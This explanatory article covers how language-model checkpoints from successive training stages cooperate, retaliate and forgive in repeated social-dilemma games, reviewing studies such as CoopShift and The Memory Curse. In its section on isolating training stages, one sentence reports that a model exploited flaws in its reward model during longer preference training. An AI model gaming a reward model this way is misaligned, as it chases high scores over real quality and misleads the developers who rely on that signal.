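# Reciprocity in repeated games across the training stages of language models

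## Repeated games, reciprocity and the stages of language-model training

Reciprocity means cooperating with those who have cooperated and refusing those who have not. Game theorists study it with repeated games, in which the same players face the same choice round after round and can see what happened before. A language model, a neural network that continues text, can play such a game if an experimenter writes the rules and past moves into a prompt and reads the next move from the model's answer.

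Developers train language models in stages, each with its own data and goal, and some publish checkpoints, which are weights saved at different points in training. Researchers can therefore have checkpoints from different stages play the same game and look for the stage at which a tendency to cooperate, retaliate or forgive appears.

### Two social dilemmas

Many of the experiments use the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players simultaneously choose whether to cooperate (C) or defect (D). *SODE* (Jung, Oh and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests of how language models behave towards other players, uses the most common payoffs. Each cell of the payoff table gives the row player's points first.

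| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The four payoffs have traditional letters: T = 5 is the temptation to defect on a cooperator, R = 3 the reward for mutual cooperation, P = 1 the punishment for mutual defection, and S = 0 the payoff of a cooperator whose partner defects. In a single round, defecting earns more whatever the other player does (5 instead of 3 if the other cooperates, 1 instead of 0 if the other defects). If both players defect for this reason, they get 1 each, although they could have got 3 each by cooperating. Taking turns exploiting each other would also earn them less than mutual cooperation, an average of 2.5 each per round.

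The public goods game extends the problem to a group. Each player holds one unit and either keeps it or puts it into a pool. The experimenter multiplies the pool and divides it equally among all the players, including those who gave nothing. *CoopShift* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026), which compares training stages across seven families of models, uses an example with three players and a multiplier of 1.8, so every unit in the pool returns 0.6 to each player. Each player ends with 1.8 if all three contribute and 1 if nobody does. A player who holds back while the other two contribute gets 2.2, and a lone contributor gets 0.6 while the others get 1.6. Contributing therefore leaves the contributor 0.4 worse off but adds 0.8 to the group's total. Retaliation is less targeted here than between two players, because someone who stops contributing to punish one free-rider also lowers the payoff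 of everyone who did contribute.

### Why repetition can sustain cooperation

By backward induction, two players who know they will play the prisoner's dilemma exactly ten times still defect in every round. Nothing they do in the tenth round can affect later play, so both defect. Their choices in the ninth round then cannot affect the tenth, so they defect in the ninth as well, and the same reasoning extends back to the first. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, the argument needs only an upper limit, known to both players, on the number of rounds.

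The argument fails when there is always some chance of another round, called the continuation probability, *p*. A payoff two rounds ahead then counts *p*² times as much as the same payoff now, because the game may end before then.

Suppose one player follows permanent retaliation: cooperate until the other player defects once, then defect for ever. (Game theorists also call this strategy grim trigger.) A partner who always cooperates can expect

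R + *p*R + *p*²R + … = R / (1 − *p*).

A partner who defects gets T once and then, since the cooperation will never come back, can do no better than P in each later round:

T + *p*P + *p*²P + … = T + *p*P / (1 − *p*).

Cooperating is at least as good when R / (1 − *p*) ≥ T + *p*P / (1 − *p*). Multiplying through by (1 − *p*) and collecting terms gives

*p* ≥ (T − R) / (T − P) = (5 − 3) / (5 − 1) = 1/2.

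Defection gains 2 points now and loses 2 points in every later round, so it is no longer worthwhile once the players can expect at least one more round. In the three-player public goods game above, the same calculation with payoffs of 2.2, 1.8 and 1 gives a lower threshold of 1/3, if everyone permanently stops contributing after the first failure to contribute.

Tit-for-tat is a milder strategy. It cooperates in the first round, then copies the other player's previous move. It became famous in the early 1980s, when the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited game theorists to submit programs to a tournament. Tit-for-tat won that tournament and a second one with 63 entries. Axelrod thought it succeeded because it never defects first, it retaliates, it forgives, and its behaviour is easy to read. Its reputation has since declined somewhat. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports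 that it came fourteenth out of fifty in a later tournament close to Axelrod's design.

Because tit-for-tat punishes for only as long as the other player keeps defecting, it takes a longer future to deter defection. Its next move depends only on the partner's last one, which leaves the partner three plans worth comparing: cooperate always, defect always, or alternate. Defecting always earns the same as it does against permanent retaliation, so it stops paying at *p* = 1/2. Alternating, beginning with a defection, earns T, S, T, S and so on, which comes to (T + *p*S) / (1 − *p*²). Steady cooperation is at least as good when R(1 + *p*) ≥ T + *p*S, that is, when

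*p* ≥ (T − R) / (R − S) = (5 − 3) / (3 − 0) = 2/3.

Both conditions must hold, so with these payoffs tit-for-tat is an equilibrium against itself (neither player can gain by switching strategies) only when *p* is at least 2/3. At *p* = 0.6, permanent retaliation deters defection but tit-for-tat does not. Steady cooperation is worth 7.5 points, compared with 6.5 for defecting against permanent retaliation and about 7.8 for alternating between defection and cooperation against tit-for-tat.

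Experiments with language models often set the probability of another round far above these thresholds. Liu and colleagues tell their models that it is 99%. Under that instruction, the shortness of the game cannot justify defection, though an expectation that the partner will defect still might.

That expectation matters because a long future makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it. Two players who always defect are also in equilibrium, at any continuation probability. A family of results known as the folk theorem shows that when players give the future enough weight, there are equilibria with any share of mutual cooperation from none to all. Tit-for-tat is also vulnerable to mistakes. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects once by accident, the other copies the defection, and the two then take turns exploiting each other, each averaging 2.5 points a round. The wronged player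 would have done better to ignore the first defection. Payoffs and continuation probability therefore do not fully determine how two players will behave, and much depends on the dispositions they bring to the game.

### Telling reciprocity from unconditional cooperation

An overall cooperation rate, the share of rounds in which a player cooperates, is a poor guide to disposition. Jung and colleagues sort the rounds by what happened in the round before. They write the player's own move first, so that CD means "I cooperated, the other defected" and DC the reverse, and they compute how often the player cooperates after each of the four outcomes. Some well-known strategies look like this:

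| Chance of cooperating after | CC | CD | DC | DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional cooperation | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Unconditional defection | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tit-for-tat | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Permanent retaliation | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Win-stay, lose-shift repeats its last move after a payoff of 5 or 3 and changes it after a 1 or a 0. A low cooperation rate after CD is retaliation. A high rate after DC is forgiveness in Axelrod's sense, because the player had been defecting and follows the partner back to cooperation. Jung and colleagues also subtract the rate after CD from the rate after CC to measure how far cooperation falls when the partner defects. The difference is 1 for tit-for-tat and 0 for both an unconditional cooperator and an unconditional defector, so interpreting it also requires the level of cooperation.

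Suppose two hypothetical players, Ada and Ben, respond to their partners in opposite ways. Ada cooperates with a probability of 90% if her partner cooperated in the last round and 10% if the partner defected. For Ben, these probabilities are reversed. If each plays a partner who chooses every move by coin toss, Ada and Ben have the same cooperation rate, 50%, and the same average score, 2.25 points. Yet Ada is a reciprocator, whose probability of cooperating drops by 80 percentage points after she is exploited, while Ben exploits cooperative partners and gives in to those who defect. The difference becomes clear against a partner who always defects, because Ada then cooperates in about a tenth of the rounds and Ben in about nine tenths.

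The conditional rates cannot always distinguish between strategies in self-play, where copies of one model play each other. A pair of unconditional cooperators and a pair of tit-for-tat players both produce an unbroken run of mutual cooperation (CC), so their records don't show how either pair would respond to a defection. To find out, an experimenter has to introduce a defection, either by using a scripted opponent or by giving the model a prepared record of past rounds.

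### Pretraining and instruction tuning

Training begins with pretraining, which produces a base model. Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025), in *Position*, describe pretraining as fitting a model to a very large body of web pages, textbooks, academic papers and code to maximise the probability of each token (a word or piece of a word) given the text before it. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, document the Allen Institute for AI's Olmo 3 family in unusual detail and report that this first stage used 5.5 trillion tokens for the larger models.

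Pretraining does not reward good moves in a game. Chan and colleagues argue that a base model is trained to produce plausible text, and that a correct answer is a by-product. A textbook may print a wrong solution and then explain the mistake, so a base model may continue an exam question with a wrong answer because that is plausible text. Its moves in a prisoner's dilemma may likewise be plausible continuations rather than attempts to play well. The training text surely contains accounts of grudges, favours and tit-for-tat, and a base model might reproduce those patterns. It might also just continue the sequence of moves in its prompt. Chan and colleagues describe a known copying circuit in such networks, which repeats whatever followed the same item earlier in the text. A model that copies earlier moves in this way can appear to reciprocate without taking payoffs into account.

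The next stage, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), turns a base model into an instruction-tuned model by training it on demonstrations. Each demonstration pairs an instruction with a good response, in a chat format with special markers for the user's and the assistant's turns. The model still learns to predict the next token, but only the response tokens count towards the training signal. SFT could affect reciprocity in two opposite ways. The demonstrations show an obliging assistant who never retaliates against rudeness, which might push a model towards unconditional cooperation. They also include worked solutions to textbook problems, which might push it towards defection, because the textbook answer to a one-round prisoner's dilemma is to defect.

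### Training on preferences and on checkable answers

Preference training starts from comparisons: for one prompt, a preferred response and a rejected one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer trains a second network, the reward model, to predict which response people will prefer. Reinforcement learning then makes high-scoring responses more probable, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does without the reward model. It adjusts the weights so as to increase

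log [π(a) / π₀(a)] − log [π(b) / π₀(b)],

where a is the preferred response, b the rejected one, π the probability under the model in training and π₀ the probability under the model it started from.

The judges can also be language models. To build a reward model for its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-AI (2025) had one of its earlier models compare pairs of answers, and kept 66,000 pairs whose scores clearly differed. The effect of preference training on repeated play is hard to predict from the method. If judges like agreeable answers, the training should make a model more cooperative and slower to retaliate. But judges mostly compare single replies to a user, so they do not see how a forgiving policy fares over many rounds against a player who exploits it.

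Reasoning training usually relies on reinforcement learning with problems whose answers a program can check. DeepSeek-AI used the purest form of this method for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which it trained directly from a base model, without demonstrations of how to reason. The reward had two equally weighted parts, one for a correct final answer and one for putting the reasoning between the prescribed markers. The model made 16 attempts at each question, and the training algorithm scored each attempt by subtracting the group's mean reward from its reward and dividing the result by the group's standard deviation. For example, if 4 of the 16 attempts are correct and only correctness counts, each correct attempt scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes the correct attempts more probable. Over about 10,000 steps, the model's accuracy on a mathematics competition rose from 15.6%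 to 77.9%, and its written reasoning grew much longer.

The checkable problems came from mathematics, programming, science and logic, and none of the rewards depended on another player's cooperation. This training therefore affects reciprocity only through habits that carry over to games. A habit of working out consequences leads to defection in a single-round game, and some researchers report that reasoning-trained models cooperate less. In a long game against a reciprocating partner, however, cooperation has the higher payoff by the thresholds derived above, and a model that calculates correctly should find that.

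Reasoning training differs from chain-of-thought prompting, in which the user gives the model an instruction such as "Let's think step by step." The prompt changes the model's input but not its weights, so any model can be prompted this way. Liu and colleagues have all their models, including base models, write a rationale before each move in the main games. Switching off a reasoning-trained model's long reasoning also leaves its weights unchanged, so the effects of its training remain. Some reasoning models never went through reinforcement learning of this kind. DeepSeek-AI also made smaller ones by training existing models to imitate reasoning that its large model had written.

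### Isolating a stage

Suppose a chat model cooperates in 80% of rounds and a reasoning-trained model from another company cooperates in 40%. Reasoning training may explain the difference, but so may the pretraining text, the size of the network, the demonstrations or the judges' preferences. Jung and colleagues, for example, compare chat models from the Llama and Gemma families with reasoning models from the Qwen, DeepSeek and Olmo families, each from a different developer. Such a comparison can show that the two groups play differently, but attributing the difference to one stage requires comparing checkpoints of the same model from immediately before and after that stage.

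Two models from the same company may still differ by more than one training stage. DeepSeek's chat model V3 and its reasoning model R1, for example, were trained from the same base model by separate routes. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, describes the route to R1. DeepSeek-AI first fine-tuned the base model on examples of long, tidy reasoning, then applied reinforcement learning with rule-based rewards. It then fine-tuned the model again on a mix of reasoning and general material, and ran a second round of reinforcement learning that added preference rewards for helpfulness and safety. The company says it used those preference rewards only in the last 400 of that round's 1,700 steps, because longer exposure led the model to exploit flaws in the reward model. If R1 and V3 play differently, any of these steps could be responsible, as could V3's separate training.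 R1-Zero was trained directly from the base model, but that training taught it both to reason at length and to answer questions at all. The same problem affects models from other developers who have followed this recipe; *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists Alibaba's larger Qwen 3 models and Xiaomi's MiMo 7B.

Olmo 3 offers much better material, because the Allen Institute publishes every intermediate checkpoint together with the training data. Its Think branch goes from the base model through SFT and DPO to reinforcement learning, its Instruct branch takes the same three steps with different data, and a third branch applies reinforcement learning to the base model directly. Neighbouring checkpoints on one branch are parent and child. A Think model and an Instruct model are not, and here too the labels are less pure than they look:

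- The second of the three parts of base training, which the developers call midtraining, deliberately includes instructions and written-out reasoning. An Olmo base model has therefore met both before any fine-tuning.
- The reinforcement learning of the Think branch covers general chat as well as checkable problems, with another language model as the judge.
- Ettinger and colleagues also tried fine-tuning a model on reasoning demonstrations before its Instruct demonstrations, and its average over ten benchmarks rose from 44.5 to 47.8. Developers thus have a motive to put reasoning data into the ancestry of a model that answers without visible reasoning.

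Published records of which model was trained from which can also have gaps. Liu and colleagues checked these records for each of their checkpoints. InternLM2 has two released base models, and they used the one named in the fine-tuned model's documentation. For SmolLM2, the documentation says the fine-tuned model was trained from a version adapted to longer texts, but they used the ordinary base release, so the step between their two checkpoints includes slightly more than fine-tuning. They also use a single name for the last stage, although it was DPO in four model families, forms of RLHF in two, and reinforcement learning on mathematics in one.

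Checkpoints are harder to compare in a repeated game than on a one-off question. In self-play, replacing one checkpoint with the next changes both players, and therefore the history they respond to in later rounds. A small change in readiness to retaliate can then grow into a large gap in cooperation by round 200. Giving both checkpoints the same prepared history removes that feedback and allows a direct comparison of their responses, but they might never have produced that history themselves.

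## Checkpoint comparisons: how much each training stage cooperates

In *CoopShift*, Liu and colleagues took three checkpoints from each of seven lineages: the base model, the instruction-tuned (SFT) model, and a later model trained on preferences or rewards, here called the last stage. The 21 checkpoints are fairly small, with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). Three of the lineages build on another developer's base model: Zephyr on Mistral's 7B, Tülu 3 on Meta's Llama 3.1, and NVIDIA's Nemotron-Cascade on Alibaba's Qwen3.

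### Seven games and 84 payoff settings

The checkpoints played seven games, the first six of which offer one cooperative and one uncooperative action:

- Public goods: the game described earlier, with three or five players and a return of 0.4 to 0.8 to each player for every unit contributed.
- Donation prisoner's dilemma: each of three players can pay a cost to benefit the other two. The two benefits together come to between 1.1 and 2.4 times the cost.
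- Common-pool resource: three players draw on a shared resource. Drawing more pays the individual but lowers the value of every unit drawn.
- Volunteer's dilemma: all three players benefit if at least one of them pays a cost.
- Assurance: each of three players either takes a safe 3 points or joins a project, which pays slightly more than 3 if enough players join and nothing if too few do.
- Trust: an investor decides whether to invest 10 points, and two trustees decide whether they would send back enough to give the investor a profit.
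- Traveler's dilemma: two players each claim an amount. Equal claims pay out in full. Otherwise both receive the lower claim, plus a bonus for the player who made it and minus the same sum for the other.

Liu and colleagues varied the costs, benefits and group sizes to create 84 payoff settings. Copies of one checkpoint filled every seat and played 200 rounds, five times per setting, for a total of 8,820 runs in which the model could see the last forty rounds. The prompt stated the 99% chance of another round and set the goal of earning the most points in the long run, but did not mention that recording would stop at round 200. The model wrote its rationale before choosing an action label. The researchers also ran the games with only two rounds visible, and asked for single decisions with no history.

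### Average levels by stage

The table gives average cooperation rates (%) when forty rounds are visible. The first number in each cell is for the payoffs most favourable to cooperation, and the second is for the least favourable. For the Traveler's dilemma, the numbers are average claims on a scale from 0 (the lowest allowed) to 100.

| Game | Base | SFT | Last stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 59.8 → 57.2 | 43.2 → 33.7 | 42.2 → 31.4 |
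| Donation prisoner's dilemma | 54.3 → 54.3 | 15.9 → 13.4 | 11.7 → 8.7 |
| Common-pool resource | 68.0 → 65.6 | 31.4 → 27.1 | 23.6 → 19.5 |
| Volunteer's dilemma | 80.6 → 70.2 | 51.9 → 42.3 | 46.0 → 33.8 |
| Assurance | 87.2 → 87.3 | 80.8 → 75.0 | 85.2 → 76.4 |
| Traveler's dilemma (claim) | 39.6 → 37.9 | 67.2 → 67.4 | 62.6 → 60.4 |

On these averages, most of the fall in cooperation happens during SFT. In the donation game at the highest return, the cooperation rate drops by 38 percentage points between the base and SFT checkpoints and by another 4 at the last stage. The six two-action games have 68 payoff settings in total. Average cooperation is below the base average in 66 of them after SFT and in 64 after the last stage.

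The payoffs do not require the later checkpoints to defect. In the donation game, permanent retaliation can sustain cooperation when the continuation probability is at least the cost divided by the total benefit to others, which is 1/2.4 ≈ 0.42 at the highest return and 1/1.1 ≈ 0.91 at the lowest. In public goods, with *n* players and a return of α per unit to each of them, the threshold is (1 − α) / [(*n* − 1)α], or at most 0.75 in these settings. The stated continuation probability of 0.99 exceeds all of these thresholds. Players also earn fewer points when they cooperate less. With a donation cost of 0.6 and the highest return, they average about 2.46 points a round if they give 54.3% of the time and about 2.10 if they give 11.7% of the time.

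More cooperation is not always better, however. The Volunteer's dilemma needs one volunteer per round, so a rate of 80% mostly means duplicated costs. When volunteering costs 87.5% of the benefit, three players who all volunteer keep an eighth of the benefit each, while three who take turns keep about 71% on average. The last-stage rate of 33.8% at that cost is close to the one in three that turn-taking would produce. (It could also come from players volunteering at random, in which case nobody would volunteer in about 30% of rounds.)

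In Assurance, the stages cooperate at similar rates, with 87.2%, 80.8% and 85.2% for the highest reward. If the others join the project, joining yields more than the safe option even in a single round, so players need confidence that the others will join but don't have to threaten retaliation to keep the group cooperating. The later checkpoints therefore cooperate most in the game where cooperation best serves a player's short-term interest.

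The later checkpoints also respond more to changes in payoffs than the base models do. Liu and colleagues fitted a straight line to the rates at four payoff values and measured its drop from the most to the least favourable value. In public goods, the average drop is 2.9 points for the base models, 9.8 after SFT and 10.5 at the last stage. In Assurance, it is 0.0, 7.7 and 12.0. In the donation game, the models respond little at any stage, perhaps because the later checkpoints already give so rarely. In the Volunteer's dilemma, the base models respond almost as much as the others (9.8, 10.2 and 12.8).

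In the Traveler's dilemma, however, the cooperative choice, claiming a high amount, becomes much more common after SFT. A general loss of cooperativeness during fine-tuning would not explain this increase.

### What the averages combine

An average of 59.8% describes none of the seven base models in public goods. The results for each lineage are again in per cent, from the highest return to the lowest:

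| Lineage | Base | SFT | Last stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 | 99.8 → 99.9 | 40.7 → 37.3 | 34.1 → 36.3 |
| DeepSeekMath | 98.6 → 98.8 | 35.6 → 35.4 | 3.8 → 3.1 |
| Llama 3.1 / Tülu 3 | 98.5 → 98.4 | 50.6 → 26.2 | 45.4 → 18.0 |
| Mistral / Zephyr | 47.9 → 47.9 | 56.8 → 51.6 | 90.6 → 84.1 |
| InternLM2 | 36.9 → 37.9 | 46.4 → 34.4 | 54.4 → 40.7 |
| OLMo 3 | 20.3 → 4.8 | 8.5 → 4.9 | 16.1 → 9.0 |
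| Qwen3 / Nemotron-Cascade | 16.8 → 12.8 | 63.9 → 46.1 | 50.7 → 28.7 |

SFT lowers contributions by about 20 percentage points on average across the seven lineages, but the effect varies widely. Three base models contribute about 99% of the time whatever the payoff, and SFT lowers their contribution rate by roughly 60 points. In the other four lineages, SFT changes the rate by −3, +3, +6 and +37 points, averaged over all payoffs. Liu and colleagues calculate that differences between lineages account for 91% of the variation in the gap between base and SFT models, and differences between payoff settings account for the rest.

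Seven lineages are a small sample for an effect that varies this much. A conventional 95% interval for the average gap in the public goods game is about −58 to +17 points, so these data are compatible with no average effect. The fall in the common-pool game is better supported, because its interval of about −62 to −7 points excludes zero.

Zephyr is the clearest exception to the general pattern. Its contributions in the public goods game rise at both training steps, to 90.6% after preference training, but its giving in the donation game falls across the same three checkpoints, from 47.1% to 31.6% to 19.0%. The two games have almost the same incentives. At the lowest public goods return, a contributor gives up 0.6 and adds 0.8 or 1.6 to the others' total, depending on group size. That is 1.3 or 2.7 times what the contributor gives up, which is close to the range in the donation game. Yet Zephyr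 contributes 84.1% of the time at this return and gives at most 19.0% of the time in the donation game. Its high contributions evidently don't reflect a general willingness to cooperate, and must depend on how the prompt presents the game or on details such as the points each player starts with.

### Cooperation or a habit of picking a label

A base model that contributes 99% of the time at every payoff could be an unconditional cooperator, or it could be biased towards one answer that happens to be the cooperative one. Comparing the base models across games helps distinguish these explanations. The figures are for the most favourable payoffs.

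| Base model | Public goods | Donation | Common pool | Volunteer | Assurance | Traveler's claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 | 99.8 | 99.7 | 99.6 | 99.6 | 99.1 | 3.6 |
| DeepSeekMath | 98.6 | 95.9 | 97.8 | 97.2 | 99.2 | 30.5 |
| Llama 3.1 | 98.5 | 91.4 | 91.6 | 98.6 | 99.0 | 26.6 |
| Mistral | 47.9 | 47.1 | 63.3 | 51.4 | 74.5 | 31.6 |
| InternLM2 | 36.9 | 43.0 | 45.2 | 35.5 | 40.6 | 36.2 |
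| OLMo 3 | 20.3 | 2.2 | 56.5 | 83.4 | 98.3 | 90.1 |
| Qwen3 | 16.8 | 1.0 | 22.0 | 98.3 | 99.8 | 58.5 |

SmolLM2's base model "cooperates" almost always in five games but claims close to the minimum in the sixth, the Traveler's dilemma. That makes little sense as a disposition, but it fits a habit of choosing the same label. CoopShift builds partly on the experimental framework of *The Memory Curse* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), which used the label A0 for the cooperative action in the prisoner's dilemma, public goods and trust games, and for the lowest claim in the Traveler's dilemma. A model that always answered A0 would therefore score 100% for cooperation in the first three games and 0 in the Traveler's dilemma. CoopShift does not list its labels, so the evidence for this explanation is circumstantial.

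A model that cooperated consistently would have to choose differently labeled actions in different games. In *The Memory Curse*, Llama-3.3-70B, a much larger fine-tuned model, did this. When it could see at least one past round, it chose A0 in at least 99.8% of public goods decisions and A3, the highest claim, in at least 99.9% of Traveler's dilemma decisions.

The evidence against the DeepSeekMath and Llama 3.1 base models is less clear. Their claims average around 30, while random claims would average 50. In the common-pool game, both cooperate less at the two middle payoff values (about 83% and 76%) than at either end (about 98% and 91%). If a player were responding to the temptation to take more, its cooperation should change steadily in one direction, so something other than the incentive seems to be affecting these answers.

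Mistral's flat 48% looks more like a coin toss. If each decision were an independent toss at that rate, the averages of separate runs would have a standard deviation of about 1.3 points. The actual figure is between 0.9 and 2.1, depending on the payoff. Groups of reciprocators should vary much more, because early cooperation or defection tends to lead to more of the same. The OLMo 3 base model shows such a spread, with a standard deviation of 23.7 points at the highest return. Mistral's model does distinguish a little between games, since it joins the Assurance project about three quarters of the time. InternLM2's base model hardly distinguishes between them. Its scores all lie between 35 and 46, whereas after SFT they range from 27.9 in the common-pool game to 71.1 in Assurance.

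The OLMo 3 and Qwen3 base models almost never donate, mostly withhold contributions, and join the Assurance project nearly every time. OLMo 3's rate of volunteering also falls from 83.4% to 30.3% as the cost rises. This pattern could come from attention to the payoffs, but not from a fixed habit of choosing one label. These two models account for most of the base models' small average response to payoffs. OLMo 3's play may also partly reflect the instructions in its midtraining.

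#### What a control for labels would do

Language models can favor an option because of its label, such as "A", or its position in the list. *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (2023) separates these two biases in multiple-choice questions. Shuffling the labels among the options barely changed the bias, while removing the labels notably reduced it, which suggests that the label is a main cause. In two-player games, *Are Large Language Models Strategic Decision Makers?* (2024) found that Llama-3-8B chose label A more often when A came first. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) reversed the order of the actions in repeated games and found that the excess probability stayed with the letter A, so the bias there came from the letter rather than its position.

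Experimenters can control for both habits by varying the options' labels and order. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) used one of six pairs of neutral letters, such as J and F, in each trial and randomized the order of the two options every round. A model that always picked the first option, or always picked the same letter, would then cooperate about half the time. CoopShift does not report varying the labels or their order. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) acknowledges that its main experiment always labelled the options A and B and listed A first.

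If the three flat 99% scores are purely label habits, random labels would bring them down to 50%. The base average in public goods at the highest return would then fall from 59.8% to roughly 39%, below the SFT average of 43.2%. In the donation game, it would fall from 54.3% to about 35%, still well above the SFT average of 15.9%. Random labels might also shift the SFT scores, since fine-tuned models can have odd answering habits too. *The Memory Curse* reports that Gemma-3-12B, answering without written reasoning, contributed to the public good 0% of the time with two visible rounds, 79.2% with three and 0% with five.

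Repeated play can also reinforce a model's preference for one label. The prompts in *The Memory Curse* list past rounds as short strings of labels and payoffs. If CoopShift's records look similar and a base model favours one label, its prompt soon contains forty copies of that label, and the copying tendency described earlier makes another likely. Writing a rationale first doesn't necessarily break the pattern, because a base model may produce a plausible rationale that is unconnected to its choice.

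#### The critique of testing base models

Chan and colleagues object more generally to testing base models on tasks they were not trained to do. They compare this to testing an image classifier trained to separate benign from malignant tumours on how well it predicts the patients' sex. Its errors would be weak evidence of how a classifier trained to predict sex would behave. By the same argument, researchers cannot assume that a base model's answer is an attempt at the task, or that findings about base models carry over to models trained to follow instructions.

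Chan and colleagues' argument concerns reasoning, where answers are correct or incorrect, and it applies only partly to cooperation. Plausible continuations are worth examining in a study of where reciprocity comes from, because they show which patterns of play the model learned in pretraining. But the model has to be continuing the game. If a base model answers A0 regardless of what A0 means, its score doesn't measure cooperativeness, and the difference between that score and the SFT score mostly measures whether fine-tuning taught the model to read the question. This problem affects comparisons between the SFT and last-stage checkpoints less, since developers have trained both to follow instructions.

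Leaving out the three lineages with flat 99% base scores changes the results considerably. At the most favourable payoffs, average contributions to the public good in the remaining four rise at each stage, from 30.5% to 43.9% to 53.0%. Donations fall only from 23.3% to 19.0% to 16.3%, and the increase in Traveler's dilemma claims after SFT shrinks from 28 points to 10. Cooperation in the common-pool game still drops substantially, from 46.8% to 30.7% to 28.7%.

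This exclusion also introduces bias, because dropping the highest-scoring base models lowers the base average. The reason for excluding them is their low Traveler's dilemma claims, which are persuasive evidence for SmolLM2 but only suggestive for the other two. SFT probably reduces restraint in the common-pool game, but its effects on donations and public goods contributions are uncertain until someone repeats the games with randomised labels.

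### The effect of the last stage

The last-stage averages combine six lineages that end with preference training and one, DeepSeekMath, that ends with reinforcement learning on mathematics. DeepSeekMath's public goods contributions at the highest return fall from 35.6% to 3.8% after this last stage, a drop to which preference training did not contribute.

With DeepSeekMath included, the average at that return falls by one point from SFT to the last stage. Without it, the average rises by four points, from 44.5% to 48.6%. If Zephyr is also excluded, the average falls again, from 42.0% to 40.1%. Among the six preference-trained lineages, contributions rise in three (OLMo 3, InternLM2 and Zephyr) and fall in three (SmolLM2, Tülu 3 and Nemotron-Cascade).

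In other games, average cooperation falls slightly in the last stage when DeepSeekMath is left out. At the most favourable payoffs, it falls from 16.6% to 12.6% in the donation game, from 27.6% to 26.1% in the common-pool game and from 53.0% to 51.0% in the Volunteer's dilemma. These changes are small, individual lineages move in both directions, and Zephyr moves in opposite directions in the public goods and donation games, so the results do not support a general claim that preference training makes models more or less cooperative.

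The difference between last-stage and SFT models also depends on the length of the game. When Liu and colleagues asked for a single public goods decision, with no history and no mention of later rounds, the last-stage models contributed 8.6 points more often than the SFT models on average. Over 200 rounds, they contributed 0.8 points less often. The shift is most consistent in the Volunteer's dilemma, where the last stage is 2.7 points more cooperative than SFT in single decisions and 7.3 points less cooperative in repeated play, and the difference moves in that direction in all seven lineages. Later training may therefore make a model more generous in a single decision but less cooperative when it can see its own and its partners' earlier moves.

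## Checkpoint comparisons: how each stage responds to past rounds

Language models often cooperate less when they see a longer record of past rounds. Reciprocity needs very little memory. Tit-for-tat looks back one round, and permanent retaliation requires remembering only whether the other player has ever defected. A longer record ought to help or make no difference, since a player can always ignore the older rounds. *Evolutionary dynamics of memory-based strategies in repeated and structured social interactions* (2025) reports that longer memory promotes cooperation in infinitely repeated games in evolutionary models, where strategies that earn more spread through a population.

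### The memory curse

In *The Memory Curse*, Liu and colleagues varied the history limit, the number of past rounds shown to a model when it chooses, from 0 to 80. They tested seven post-trained models, from Mistral-7B to GPT-OSS-120B, in four games: the prisoner's dilemma, a three-player public goods game, a Traveler's dilemma with four possible claims, and a two-player trust game. Each model played copies of itself for up to 500 rounds, with three runs per setting. They gave the models the same continuation probability and long-run goal as in CoopShift's prompt, and told them to write out their reasoning before each choice.

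The table gives cooperation rates (%) by history limit for five of the 28 combinations of model and game.

| Model and game | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, prisoner's dilemma | 47.4 | 99.1 | 92.1 | 36.2 | 23.4 | 16.7 | 12.3 | 20.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, trust | 3.4 | 82.8 | 92.7 | 98.7 | 57.6 | 14.8 | 14.4 | 7.3 |
| Gemma-3-12B, trust | 1.4 | 0.1 | 51.2 | 44.9 | 31.8 | 20.4 | 11.8 | 9.5 |
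| Mistral-7B, public goods | 65.6 | 100.0 | 74.9 | 64.6 | 60.1 | 55.3 | 55.1 | 50.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, public goods | 2.9 | 100.0 | 99.8 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

With no past rounds visible, the models mostly defect. In the public goods game, six of the seven contribute at most about 11% of the time. Showing them one or two rounds usually raises cooperation sharply. Liu and colleagues find that showing more rounds than that lowers cooperation in 18 combinations of model and game, an effect they call the memory curse. In 10 others, cooperation stays at roughly 95% or more. Among the 18, the drop between two and eighty visible rounds ranges from 3 percentage points (Mistral-7B in the trust game) to 85 (GPT-OSS-120B in the same game). Yet GPT-OSS-120B always cooperates in the prisoner's dilemma when it can see at least one past round, so a model can show the memory curse in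 one game and not in another.

Their explanation begins with a stray defection. The partner retaliates, and both defections stay in the prompt. A defection remains visible for the next two choices when the limit is two rounds, and for the next eighty when the limit is eighty. Meanwhile, retaliation adds more defections, and the models increasingly continue the pattern. Separate runs also diverge more when more rounds are visible. In the public goods game, the standard deviation of Llama-4-Scout's contribution rate across runs is 0.2 points with two visible rounds and 24 points with eighty, as one would expect if an early accident can decide the rest of a game.

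The researchers also counted words in 378,000 pieces of written reasoning. Words about risk and betrayal were about as common when models saw eighty past rounds as when they saw two, but words about cooperation became rarer, by 57% in GPT-OSS-20B. They conclude that the models lose sight of mutual benefit rather than becoming more suspicious. The word counts are weak evidence about causes, because a player whose group has stopped cooperating has less cooperation to write about. In a related count, the researchers took words including "pattern" and "consistently" as signs of backward-looking reasoning, but a longer record would make those words more likely anyway.

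### Content, length and copying

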